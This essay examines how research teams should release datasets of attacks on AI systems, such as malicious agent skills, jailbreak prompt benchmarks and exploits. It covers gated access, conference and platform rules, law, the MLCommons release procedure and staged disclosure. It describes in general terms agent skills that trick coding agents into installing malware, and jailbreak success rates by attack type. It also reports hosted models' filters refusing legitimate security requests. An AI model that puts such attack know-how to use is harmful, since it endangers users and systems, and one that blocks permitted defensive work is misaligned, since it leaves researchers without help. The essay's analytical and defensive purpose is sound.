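The same applies to gated datasets. A researcher writing a paper can wait two weeks for a collection of malicious skills, but someone trying to stop a new campaign like ClawHavoc can't wait that long to compare it with older attacks. A human reviewer can consider who is asking and why, which the safeguards on the hosted models couldn't do, but a reviewer also takes longer and may be away.

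### Who gets approved

There seem to be no published figures on how many requests for gated AI safety datasets succeed, or how long applicants wait. A team that approves requests could easily collect and publish yearly figures on how many it received, how many it granted and the typical delay. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a team answers every genuine request within a day or has stopped reading requests altogether.

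The second kind of gate may become common as datasets get older. Many dataset builders are students or researchers on short contracts, and they may change jobs or lose the email address that applicants have to write to. They can reduce this risk by naming an institution as the contact or setting a date after which the files become public.

Both Backstabber's Knife Collection and Liu and colleagues require an institutional email address for access, which excludes independent researchers and hobbyists. The rule probably also makes access harder for people at little-known universities, because a reviewer may not recognise the university.

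Some of these people do useful work. Yang and colleagues tested four detectors that skill marketplaces use and two that they don't. Skill-vetter, one of the two that marketplaces don't use, scored best on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Its publisher, a ClawHub user called spclaudehome, might struggle to pass a check of institutional email addresses. The example has limits, because skill-vetter is a set of written instructions for a coding agent, and someone could write those without a collection of malicious skills.

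The same study's second author was at a high school. A pupil who used a school email address to ask for malware would probably not receive any, but this one was working with university researchers who could get it. Access through personal contacts does little for people who don't already know someone in the field.

### How restricted data travels

Yang and colleagues also show how files move between research teams. Liu and colleagues gave them 157 skills directly. Yang's team also used 154 malicious skills from another benchmark, SkillSafetyBench, which they took from a copy in MalSkillBench.

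Copying of this kind is normal and often useful, since a researcher can get several collections in one download. But the people who made the first collection no longer control who receives it. If they find a mistake or decide that a file is too dangerous, they can correct their own version, but they may not know where the other copies are. A file is only as restricted as its least protected copy, which for most of Liu and colleagues' skills is the public text in *Malicious SkillBench*.

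Some researchers respect other people's access restrictions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* page is part of a database that records how AI models answered individual test questions. Because h4rm3l is a gated set of jailbreak tests, the database stores an identifier in place of each question's text and refers readers to the original source.

The page nevertheless displays sample test records, including the full jailbreak prompts sent to the models and, in some cases, the harmful answers. These are the most sensitive parts of the data. The database withholds the underlying requests, which are the least sensitive part because anyone can download them from AdvBench. The practical danger is small because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the answers on the page are fairly general.

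The lab followed the dataset's rule for the questions, but the same text was in another part of the data. To prevent this, the terms of a gated dataset could extend the restriction to test records, model outputs and any other file that quotes the items.

### Do gates deter casual misuse?

Supporters of gated release usually accept that it won't stop a determined thief, but they argue that most people who might misuse a dataset aren't that persistent. A teenager who finds a working exploit in a public folder may try it, but is unlikely to make up a research project and apply for access from a university address.

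Access restrictions plausibly reduce misuse by making malicious files less convenient to get. The link between exploit kits and real attacks supports this indirectly, since it suggests that convenience affects what criminals use. But nobody has measured how many people the restrictions keep out or what those people would have done with the files.

The benefit of restricting access also depends on whether the same attack is available elsewhere. If it is on GitHub, a casual attacker will get it there, and the restriction will inconvenience only the researchers who follow the rules. But restricting access to a new, tested exploit that exists nowhere else could prevent most of the misuse.

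A variation on the earlier invented example shows how much the effect of a gate depends on leaks. In that example, publishing an exploit for a flaw with many unpatched users added $5 million of damage and prevented $1.5 million, for a marginal harm of $3.5 million. Suppose a gate stops 95 percent of the extra attempts but also halves the benefit to defenders. The added damage falls to $250,000 and the damage prevented to $750,000, so the gated release prevents $500,000 more damage than it adds.

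If one of the approved users posts the exploit publicly at the start, the marginal harm goes back up to $3.5 million. With a probability *p* that this happens, the expected result is:

Expected marginal harm = *p* × $3,500,000 − (1 − *p*) × $500,000

This is zero when *p* is 12.5 percent. Above that, the researchers would have done better not to share the exploit. If they approve 100 people who are equally likely to leak it, independently of one another, each person's chance of leaking it has to stay below about 1 in 750 for sharing to be worthwhile. With 10 people, the limit is about 1 in 75.

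The real numbers could be very different, but each additional person given access clearly makes a leak more likely. Makers who expect thousands of users should assume that the files will eventually become public, and decide whether they could accept that. Those who need only a few companies to build defences can give access only to people they know, which protects the files much better.

Access restrictions also have to work for longer on some artifacts than on others. A restriction on an exploit has to work only until most users have installed the patch, but one on a jailbreak prompt for an open-weight model may have to work for years, while the number of people with a copy keeps growing.

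## Which rules bind the people who publish?

A team that builds a dataset of working attacks mostly decides for itself who can have the files. But a conference can reject its paper, a hosting platform can delete its files, and in some countries prosecutors can charge people who supply attack tools. Few of the people who wrote these rules had AI datasets in mind, and some of the rules push researchers towards open publication.

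### NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. In Question 11, authors state whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that have a high risk of misuse. They answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist, but according to its 2026 template, answering "No" or "N/A" is generally not a reason for rejection.

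A "Yes" can mean very different things. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), a paper on attacks that combine several agent skills, lists three safeguards. The researchers notified the affected operators, removed sensitive payloads from the public version, and control access to the files, forbidding redistribution and commercial reuse.

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, also answer "Yes". They show that an attacker can make a robot cause an accident by rearranging objects in the room, for example by resting something heavy on an object the robot will move. Their code and data are on a public GitHub page, and the only safeguard is a set of usage guidelines restricting them to defensive research. That may be enough here, since the attacker needs access to the room and could probably think of the trick unaided. But the same safeguard statement could be written for a dataset of working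 exploits. These answers are self-reported, so they don't show what NeurIPS reviewers would accept.

Reviewers can also send a paper to ethics specialists, but NeurIPS asks them to do this only if the work seems to raise an ethical problem that they don't feel able to judge themselves. One of its examples is a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that lacks proper gating. None involves malicious software.

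NeurIPS is much stricter about openness. Most dataset papers go to its Evaluations & Datasets Track, which requires accepted papers to make their code and data public by the deadline for final versions. Reviewers must be able to get the data without asking the lead researcher. If a team doesn't publish its dataset in time, the conference may remove the paper from its proceedings.

NeurIPS (2026) allows gated datasets only as "an exceptional measure". The gate must be necessary for the public good, as with sensitive medical data, and the approval procedure must already exist. The procedure must also be open to a large section of the public, give people access quickly and be guaranteed to last for many years. NeurIPS suggests PhysioNet as a model, a medical data archive that gives access to anyone who learns and accepts its rules for handling data about people. NeurIPS can reject a paper that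 misuses the exception.

A small team that reads each request itself, as several teams with malicious-skill datasets do, would struggle to meet these conditions. It can't easily promise fast answers for many years, and if it grants access to a large section of the public, it will admit many of the people it means to keep out. The team could ask an established archive to handle access, publish openly, or submit the paper elsewhere. It may also keep a private test set to prevent contamination, but the public part of the dataset has to be the paper's main contribution.

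A team's choice of host can force it to publish even earlier. Two of the four hosts NeurIPS recommends, Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle, let authors give reviewers a private link. On Hugging Face, the dataset has to be public when the authors submit the paper. In 2026, that was in early May, more than four months before they learned whether the conference had accepted it. A team that used Hugging Face and didn't qualify for the gated exception therefore had to release its dataset before any reviewer had considered whether that was wise.

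### USENIX Security

Exploits are a normal part of research at USENIX Security, and its rules deal with them more directly. For the 2026 conference, authors had to share their code and data openly or justify every omission when they submitted the paper. If the reviewers rejected the justification, the authors had to share the material or the paper would not be published. USENIX gave zero-day exploits as an example of material that authors might have good reason to keep private.

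USENIX required a team with one dangerous file to publish everything else. For the dangerous file, it recommended the research archive Zenodo's restricted-access setting, which lets outsiders see that a file exists and request it. USENIX would withdraw a paper's acceptance if its authors restricted harmless files.

USENIX doesn't accept GitHub as the final host for these files because it wants them to stay available permanently. That makes research easier to check in ten years, but also makes a mistaken release harder to undo.

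For 2027, USENIX lists "adversarial risk" among the acceptable reasons for not sharing material publicly. It still asks authors to show the material to reviewers if they can, and reviewers must keep it confidential. This is better than only promising access on request, because independent reviewers can look at the evidence before the paper is published.

USENIX Security has loosened its ethics rules. In 2026, authors had to discuss ethics in a separate section, according to USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*. IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026* reports that they also had to attest that they had read the conference's guidelines and considered the ethics of their work. For 2027, the ethics section is only "strongly encouraged", while the section on sharing data is still compulsory. A team must therefore explain in its paper why it is withholding an exploit, but not why it is publishing one.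 Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper, can ask for more information and can recommend rejection.

Security researchers often base their ethical analysis on the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Beneficence is the most relevant to a dataset of attacks, since it means weighing the benefits against the likely harms, including harms to people who never took part in the research. The report is guidance and has no force unless a conference or university adopts it. A team that uses it must still estimate how likely misuse is, which is usually what people disagree about.

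### GitHub and Hugging Face

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released patches for flaws in Exchange, its email server, that attackers were already using. About a week later, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws into an attack. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours. It said its rules didn't allow exploit code for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were using.

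Many security researchers objected. Dave Kennedy, who founded the security company TrustedSec, complained that Microsoft's own platform had deleted research on a Microsoft product after the patch was out. Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero argued that professionals benefit from shared tools even though attackers get them too. Marcus Hutchins defended the removal because tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. Hutchins had the stronger argument about marginal harm that week, but critics could reasonably worry about a software company deciding which research on its own flaws people could read.

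GitHub changed its policy in June 2021 after consulting its users. The new policy explicitly allows exploits, malware and research on security flaws, and GitHub assumes that people who post such material mean well. The policy prohibits using GitHub to carry out an attack, for instance by storing malware there for infected computers to download. If attackers are making widespread use of something on the site, GitHub can restrict access to it, usually by requiring people to log in. Removal is a last resort, and the owner can appeal.

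Read narrowly, this policy might not have covered the Exchange code, because attackers could copy it once and run it from their own machines. The policy clearly allows a labelled collection of malicious skills. GitHub is one of the few places with a written rule about publishing working attacks, and its rule mostly permits this.

Hugging Face's content rules have banned code designed to damage or break into computers. Taken literally, that could cover many malicious skills, yet the site hosts public collections of jailbreak prompts and software flaws. Hugging Face seems to tolerate research datasets in practice, but its written rules give a team less assurance than GitHub's do. NeurIPS leaves authors responsible for complying with their host's terms.

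An owner who gates a dataset on Hugging Face sees each applicant's username and email address and can ask further questions. But gating is optional, so a dataset with dangerous contents can stay open unless someone reports it and Hugging Face acts.

### Criminal law

Laws against computer crime mainly punish people who break into or damage computers. Some also cover people who make or supply the tools, and a dataset publisher needs to know about those laws.

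| Law | Does it cover publishing an attack tool? | What the person must know or intend |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Not in general, though it covers trafficking in passwords | Someone who helps with a crime must intend to help |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Yes, if the person makes, adapts, supplies or offers it | That it will be used for a computer crime or, for suppliers, a belief that this is likely |
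| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Yes, if the program's purpose is to spy on or intercept data | That they are preparing such a crime |
| China's 2021 rules on vulnerabilities | Yes, if the tool is specifically for attacks that use software flaws | The ban depends mainly on what the tool is for |

The British and German laws do not ban exploits outright. They follow an international treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which excludes tools that people make or share for authorised testing or protection.

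In Britain, the difficult part of section 3A for a publisher is the word "likely". Someone who posts thousands of working attacks publicly may well believe that somebody will misuse one. A team that checks applicants can more easily argue that it expected its files to go to defenders. The section also covers "any program or data held in electronic form", which is broad enough to include a malicious skill written in plain English.

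The German law covers computer programs, so it is less clear whether it would cover a skill that contains only English instructions. In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read the law narrowly. It held that the law doesn't cover a tool that merely could be used for crime, and that somebody who obtains malware for legitimate testing doesn't have the required intent. The second point matters more for malware datasets, because criminals designed the files for crime and the researchers have to rely on their own purpose.

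China's rules come closest to a direct ban on publication. They generally forbid publishing details of a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, and publishing tools made specifically to exploit flaws in attacks. People may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. A Chinese team with an exploit for an unfixed flaw therefore can't simply share it with approved researchers abroad, even if both sides want it only for defence.

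There seems to be no public record of a prosecution over an AI safety dataset. That suggests the risk is small for researchers who act in good faith, but it also means no court has decided how these laws apply to such datasets.

### What safe harbours protect

A safe harbour is a legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. Most safe harbours for security research mainly cover how researchers find flaws, rather than what they publish afterwards.

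Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors they should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, notes in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) that this policy creates no right a researcher could rely on in court and can't stop a company from suing.

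US copyright law has a similar exemption for researchers who get around software locks, though they can still face liability under other laws. The exemption covers only the act of getting around the lock. Another part of the law restricts supplying tools for this, so a researcher who is allowed to break a lock may still not be allowed to publish a program that does it. The exemption has to be renewed every three years, and the Copyright Office was taking comments on its renewal in September 2026.

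Other countries are considering changes. In July, Latvia's Ministry of Defence proposed a law that would give researchers express permission to look for flaws in the systems of essential services and other regulated organisations. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), Disclose.io's newsletter, researchers could access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery". The protection would depend on what researchers do rather than on their good intentions. *Policy Pulse* also reported that a House of Lords committee in Britain was due in September to consider an amendment calling for a review of the Computer Misuse Act.

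*Policy Pulse* reported in August that a German proposal would require the country's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, to pass zero-days to the foreign intelligence service, the BND. That could make researchers who want a flaw fixed more reluctant to report it to the BSI.

Civil courts can also order researchers to take down material that breaks no criminal law, even if no one has shown that it helped a criminal. In July, a US federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on an iPhone exploit because of a trade-secret claim, according to *Policy Pulse*.

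### Export controls

Export rules can treat open publication more leniently than restricted sharing. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added systems for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software" to their list of restricted exports. They were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls cover some of the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, but not the software itself.

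Security researchers complained that this could require them to get a licence just to report a flaw to a foreign vendor. In 2017, the members exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The controls also exclude information already in the public domain.

Under the US version of these rules, information generally counts as published only if people can pass it on freely. If a US university posts a detailed guide to building an exploit, and anyone can read it on a public website, the guide normally falls outside the controls. If the university instead sends the guide to one approved researcher abroad and forbids redistribution, it may have to check whether it needs a licence or qualifies for an exemption. Restricting access can therefore create a legal question that open release avoids. This will rarely decide how a team releases its files, because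 few AI safety datasets are likely to contain controlled material.

### Duties on companies

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on makers of software and connected devices. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the other requirements apply from December 2027. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

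These deadlines don't apply to a university team that publishes an exploit. But if criminals then use the exploit, the manufacturer has to start reporting. The law may gradually produce better records of when attacks begin, which would help researchers study whether published exploits cause them.

American states have concentrated on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Disclose.io reviewed ten bills from seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to take steps such as publishing a safety framework, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. None of them creates an offence for researchers or contains a safe harbour for security research that uses an AI model.

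*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* argues that the laws could still make research harder. Most of the bills count some AI-enabled cyberattacks as catastrophic risks, usually only if they cause at least $1 billion in damage or dozens of deaths or serious injuries. Developers have to show how they reduce that risk, and the obvious way is to filter out requests that look like hacking. These filters can also block defenders, as Hugging Face's investigators found. Disclose.io calls the link between the filters and state law an inference, since no state law requires filters and developers had them before these laws existed.

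The filters already differ a lot between companies. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested two hosted models on 5,000 requests to write commands for common security tools. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to answer 12 of them, while 1,325 of Claude Opus 5's answers were blocked or missing. Both developers are American companies subject to the same state laws, so most of this difference probably comes from their own choices. The difference affects dataset makers because many use hosted models to write, label or test attacks.

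Connecticut's law has the most useful definition of a cyberattack for researchers. It covers only people who lacked authorisation or exceeded it, so an authorised test doesn't count. Disclose.io wants other states to copy this definition and add a sentence confirming that developers don't have to block good-faith research. Disclose.io also notes that New York exempts accredited universities doing AI research from developers' duties but has no similar exemption for independent researchers.

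### Licences and standards

Copyright licences and contracts can restrict publication more firmly than any rule about danger. For example, the licences on the sources of *Malicious SkillBench* limit redistribution of complete skill packages. A model's terms of use can also forbid publishing test results. Maple and colleagues would have let a developer block publication of its model's jailbreak scores on that basis, but none of the eight models they tested had such a term.

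A draft technical standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, might eventually fill part of the gap. It belongs to an international series on testing AI systems. Maple and colleagues report that MLCommons and other experts proposed material on responsible disclosure for it. The final text may leave that material out, and ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. If the standard does include disclosure rules, a government or company that buys AI tests could require evaluators to follow them.

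For now, a team could collect jailbreak prompts that work on open-weight models, post them on its own website and describe them in a preprint without anyone's approval. The rules of conferences and of platforms such as GitHub wouldn't apply. University ethics boards mostly review research on people, so they may never see the project. Computer-crime laws would seldom apply, because getting a model to write harmful text on your own machine isn't breaking into a computer. No general law in the US or Britain requires the team to warn the model's developer first. These prompts are therefore among the artifacts with the fewest rules about publication, even though they are the hardest to make safe after release.

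## How can a research team decide what to release?

There are few rules on publishing working attacks, so a research team that has collected them needs its own procedure for deciding which parts to release. The fullest published example seems to be the one Maple and colleagues describe for version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which tested eight open-weight models.

### The MLCommons procedure

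MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result. It also judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not the harm it would usually cause. For a jailbreak prompt, the worst harm can be much greater than the usual harm.

For each type of hazard, MLCommons considered six factors:

- severity, or how bad the worst realistic harm would be
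- scale, or how many people it could affect
- reversibility, or whether anyone could undo it
- lawful purpose, or whether the content has legitimate uses
- the limiting factor, or whether attackers lack information or something else, such as materials
- the sophistication of the people likely to act on it.

MLCommons applied these factors to test results as well as to prompts and code, since an attacker could use a table of the models that help most with weapons to choose one. It published an overall grade for each model and a figure for how much jailbreaks weakened it. It published results for individual hazards and types of attack only as averages across all eight models. It withheld the prompts and code, as well as the models, prompts and thresholds inside its grading software. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the withheld material under controlled conditions.

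Even average success rates can help an attacker a little, because they show which types of attack work best. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 15 percent for encoding tricks and several other types. But role-play jailbreaks were already well known, so publishing these averages probably gave attackers very little new information.

The factors led to different plans for two of the most serious hazards. Weapons that can kill large numbers of people could cause a catastrophe, and attackers lack the specialised knowledge they need, so MLCommons expects to keep publishing only averages for this hazard. Child sexual exploitation is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, but MLCommons expects to publish results for each model later because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to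 such abuse.

A member organisation suggested that MLCommons publish results for a particular model and hazard only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. The benchmark can't yet produce these margins. It used only 24 requests per hazard, so one unsafe answer to a plain request moves a model's rate by about four percentage points. The grading software also gives only a yes-or-no verdict, with no measure of confidence.

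In a check against human judgements, the software passed 16.4 percent of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. These error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because the software would then have rated at least 37.9 percent of the jailbreak answers unsafe, and it rated only 18.7 percent of them unsafe. The errors must vary a lot with the material, and nobody knows how large they are for a given model and hazard. Publishing results by model and hazard now could wrongly label a model dangerous or safe.

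MLCommons has become more open over time. When MLCommons released version 0.5 in October 2025, it didn't name any of the models.

The procedure doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get, so two careful teams could apply it and disagree. It also includes little about the benefits of publishing. People can imagine a terrible use for almost any attack, so a team that considered only the worst realistic harm might never publish anything. MLCommons considered benefits when the child-safety experts raised them, but a team would do better to make this a separate step, as the marginal-harm formula does by subtracting the damage that defenders prevent.

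### An invented dataset of 200 skills

Suppose a team has confirmed 200 malicious agent skills, and 50 of them are still available on marketplaces. The worst realistic harm is probably large-scale theft. Of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected in the wild, 247 targeted cryptocurrency, which victims rarely recover. Malicious skills are easy to write, so thieves already have the information they need. The team should therefore worry most about releasing anything that would save an imitator real work or expose a victim.

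The team makes a separate release decision for each component, because a single decision for the whole dataset would be too strict for some parts and too loose for others.

| Component | While the 50 skills are still listed | After takedown |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Publish broad categories for all 200, without names or links | Add names and details |
| Hashes | Publish for the 150 removed skills; send the other 50 to marketplaces and scanner makers | Publish all |
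| Sanitised text | Publish for removed skills that rely on a download | Publish for the rest of these; approved researchers only for plain-English attacks that still work |
| Scripts inside the skills | Approved researchers only | The same, until current products block them |
| Exposed credentials | Warn the owners; release to nobody | Release to nobody |
| Live addresses | Send to companies that can block them | The same, until each server is permanently out of use |
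| Records of successful attacks | Publish totals; tell the agents' developers | Publish edited records once the attacks stop working |

Labels carry little risk unless they help people find a skill that is still listed. A label such as "fake video summariser that installs a password stealer" might be enough to do that, so the team at first publishes only broad categories for the 50 skills. For scanner results, the team can follow MLCommons and publish each scanner's overall score without showing which skills it missed.

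Sanitising works well for skills that trick the user into installing something. If the team replaces the download address with a placeholder, the text no longer leads to any malware. The same change doesn't make a plain-English attack harmless.

Publishing a hash of the original file alongside its sanitised text can reveal what was removed. If the team has removed a short password, for example, anyone can try passwords in the gap until the hash matches. The same method might recover a familiar web address, but it would not recover a long random key. When the removed text is guessable, the team should publish a hash of the edited version only.

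Researchers don't need the real credentials, so the team can replace each one with a fake of the same length and format, which still looks like a key to detectors. Many of the real credentials belong to people who only made a mistake. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills from one marketplace. According to Wang and colleagues, it reported 520 affected skills, and the public data classes 437 of these as merely vulnerable and 83 as malicious. Other credentials belong to the attacker. Liu and colleagues found one skill that came with keys connecting its users to the attacker's workspace, which could contain other victims' data.

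An attacker's server can stay online after the skill that used it is deleted. Etteib and colleagues found campaigns in which skills from apparently unrelated publishers shared the same live servers, so an address from a deleted skill may still be serving malware to users of another. A dead address can also be unsafe, because if its registration lapses, somebody else can buy it and choose what any remaining copies of the skill download.

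The records show which agents obeyed which attacks. If the team used bait, as Liu and colleagues did, the records contain no real victim's data, but they can still reveal attacks that work on current products. The team should tell the agents' developers about these attacks first, but this can be difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) presents FLARE-AI, a tool meant to send a single report to every affected company, but the demonstration version delivered reports to only a few organisations. For now, the team may have to contact each developer directly.

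### Takedown and a dated schedule

Even when a marketplace deletes a skill quickly, copies can remain elsewhere. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a July campaign, apparently the one behind the 1.7 million downloads reported by TechRadar. The platforms removed the listings and code within twelve hours of hearing about them. Copies survived in other code repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listing, and on the machines of people who had installed the skill. The attackers had also put the same installation instructions in seven places.

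The team should therefore look for copies before it treats a skill as gone. After takedown, names and hashes help people check whether they installed one of the 50 skills, and are less likely to lead anyone to a live copy. Takedown doesn't make the scripts similarly safer to release, because the dataset may then be the easiest place to find them.

A schedule with dates keeps a slow marketplace from delaying everything:

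- Day 0: the team reports the 50 skills, warns the owners of credentials, and publishes the material in the table's middle column.
- Day 30, or on takedown if that is sooner: it publishes the names and hashes of all 200 skills.
- Day 90, or on takedown if that is sooner: it publishes the remaining sanitised text for skills that rely on a download.
- Month 12: it tests the scripts and plain-English attacks against current scanners and agents, publishes those that no longer work, and sets a new date for the others.

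Publishing names on day 30 could help someone find a malicious skill that is still listed. But people who have already installed it need the warning, and by then the marketplace has had a month to act.

The schedule also has to cover what happens if the team misses a date. Most components can become public automatically. Scripts that still work should stay withheld for now, because their release can't be undone. The team can name an institution to take over the review and give a public reason each time it extends the date, so that a temporary restriction doesn't become permanent through neglect.

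### How long a head start should last

The dates in that schedule are guesses. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how long a head start defenders should get with a new AI model, which a company can give to everyone at once, to defenders first, or to nobody.

In their game, each side attempts one step a week. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping takes one week. The average times are therefore:

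Attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

Defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10 weeks

If both sides have the model, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. An attacker with only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so on average the patch comes first. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both and leaves the attacker ahead. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than how capable the model is.

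With two flaws to fix, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release. With one flaw, it was 12 weeks. When the researchers varied their estimates of what each AI model could do, some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of the simulations. The work is therefore better evidence for having a head start than for any particular length.

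Even that conclusion depends on the assumptions. The probabilities came from GPT-5.1 playing five different experts. The researchers assumed that nothing leaks to attackers during the head start. In the game, withholding the model leaves both sides with the previous one, so complete secrecy can't give defenders an advantage. The researchers also had no data on what delay costs a company, and chose a cost at which an intermediate head start was best in a trial run. For Mythos Preview, though, some head start remained best at every cost they examined.

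Among AI safety datasets, delaying release helps most with an exploit for a flaw that many users haven't patched, because defenders can use the time to fix it. A delay helps less with jailbreak prompts for open-weight models, which nobody can patch, and with malicious skills, which the original attackers already have.

Landolt and colleagues also describe earlier models of when to disclose software flaws. Arora, Telang and Xu found in 2008 that the best deadline gives a vendor enough time to write a patch but still makes it hurry. In a 2019 model by Canann, disclosure helped only if flaws were so easy to find that attackers would strike anyway, and if enough users installed the patch. The first condition resembles MLCommons' question about whether attackers lack information.

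### Can outsiders check withheld results?

Supporters of open science object that nobody can check a result if the attacks behind it are secret. For example, after running its benchmark, MLCommons noticed that one of the eight models tested, a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, had also helped to write the prompts for one attack and choose settings for others. This may have made the model look less resistant than it is. MLCommons reported the problem and calculated that leaving out that attack wouldn't change the model's grade. But outsiders could hardly have found the problem, because they didn't have the list of attacks.

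Researchers can't always repeat a published result. MLCommons built its attacks from published work and sometimes couldn't match the success rates in the original papers. One reason was that researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't an outright refusal, while others count only an answer that fulfils the harmful request. A team can publish its definition without helping attackers.

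An outside auditor can also check a lot without making the files public, by picking 30 of the 200 skills at random and repeating the tests. If 18 or more of the 200 labels were wrong, the sample would include at least one wrong label about 95 percent of the time. The auditor and the team would still have to agree on what counts as malicious, which Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did not.

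Another objection is that restricted access favours people with money or connections. In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini describes companies that collect flaws found by AI, prepare fixes in secret, and give them to paying subscribers or approved members before the public gets them. Saini warns that the security of open-source software will come to depend on subscriptions and memberships. Landolt and colleagues' game can't measure this inequality, because it treats all defenders as a single player who always gets early access.

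A team can make access fairer by accepting a public record of security work instead of an institutional email address. It can also test outsiders' detectors on the withheld skills. Some people will still need files they can't get, which is a good reason to restrict as few components as possible.

In a May message that Tarreau also reproduces, Jacob Bachmeyer argues that developers should treat any flaw found with a publicly available AI model as already public. Several groups had reported the same flaw while it was supposed to be secret. By this reasoning, withholding a team's copy of an attack achieves little if a public model can produce an equally good one in an hour. Bachmeyer's argument doesn't apply to attacks that fail this test.

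### Who should review the decision?

People who favour caution object that research teams judge their own work. A team gains citations when others use its dataset, so it has a reason to underestimate the danger. MLCommons showed outside experts its preliminary results and release plan, and child-safety specialists in Europe and North America reviewed the part in their field. This is more than most teams do, but MLCommons still made the final decision.

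*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) argues that AI developers need outsiders to test their systems. The same reasoning applies to evaluators who decide whether their own attacks are safe to publish. A useful reviewer would have no stake in the paper and enough authority to delay its release. A conference or data archive could appoint the reviewer so that the team can't choose someone likely to agree. The reviewer should also be able to challenge unnecessary secrecy, since a team may withhold files to hide weak work or keep an advantage over competitors.

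Even a good reviewer can't foresee every combination. Wang and colleagues cite research on skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together, including combinations that get past scanners because the scanners check one skill at a time. Datasets can combine too. For example, Liu and colleagues' public labels now combine with the skill text that Wang and colleagues released.

A team can test whether withholding parts of a dataset prevents misuse by giving an outsider everything it plans to publish, a capable AI model and a day to rebuild a working attack. If the outsider succeeds easily, the withheld parts weren't providing much protection, and the team should either withhold more or stop restricting those parts. The test can't show whether someone could build an attack by combining the release with datasets that don't exist yet. Staged release helps with that risk, because the team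 can check what others have published before it releases each new component.
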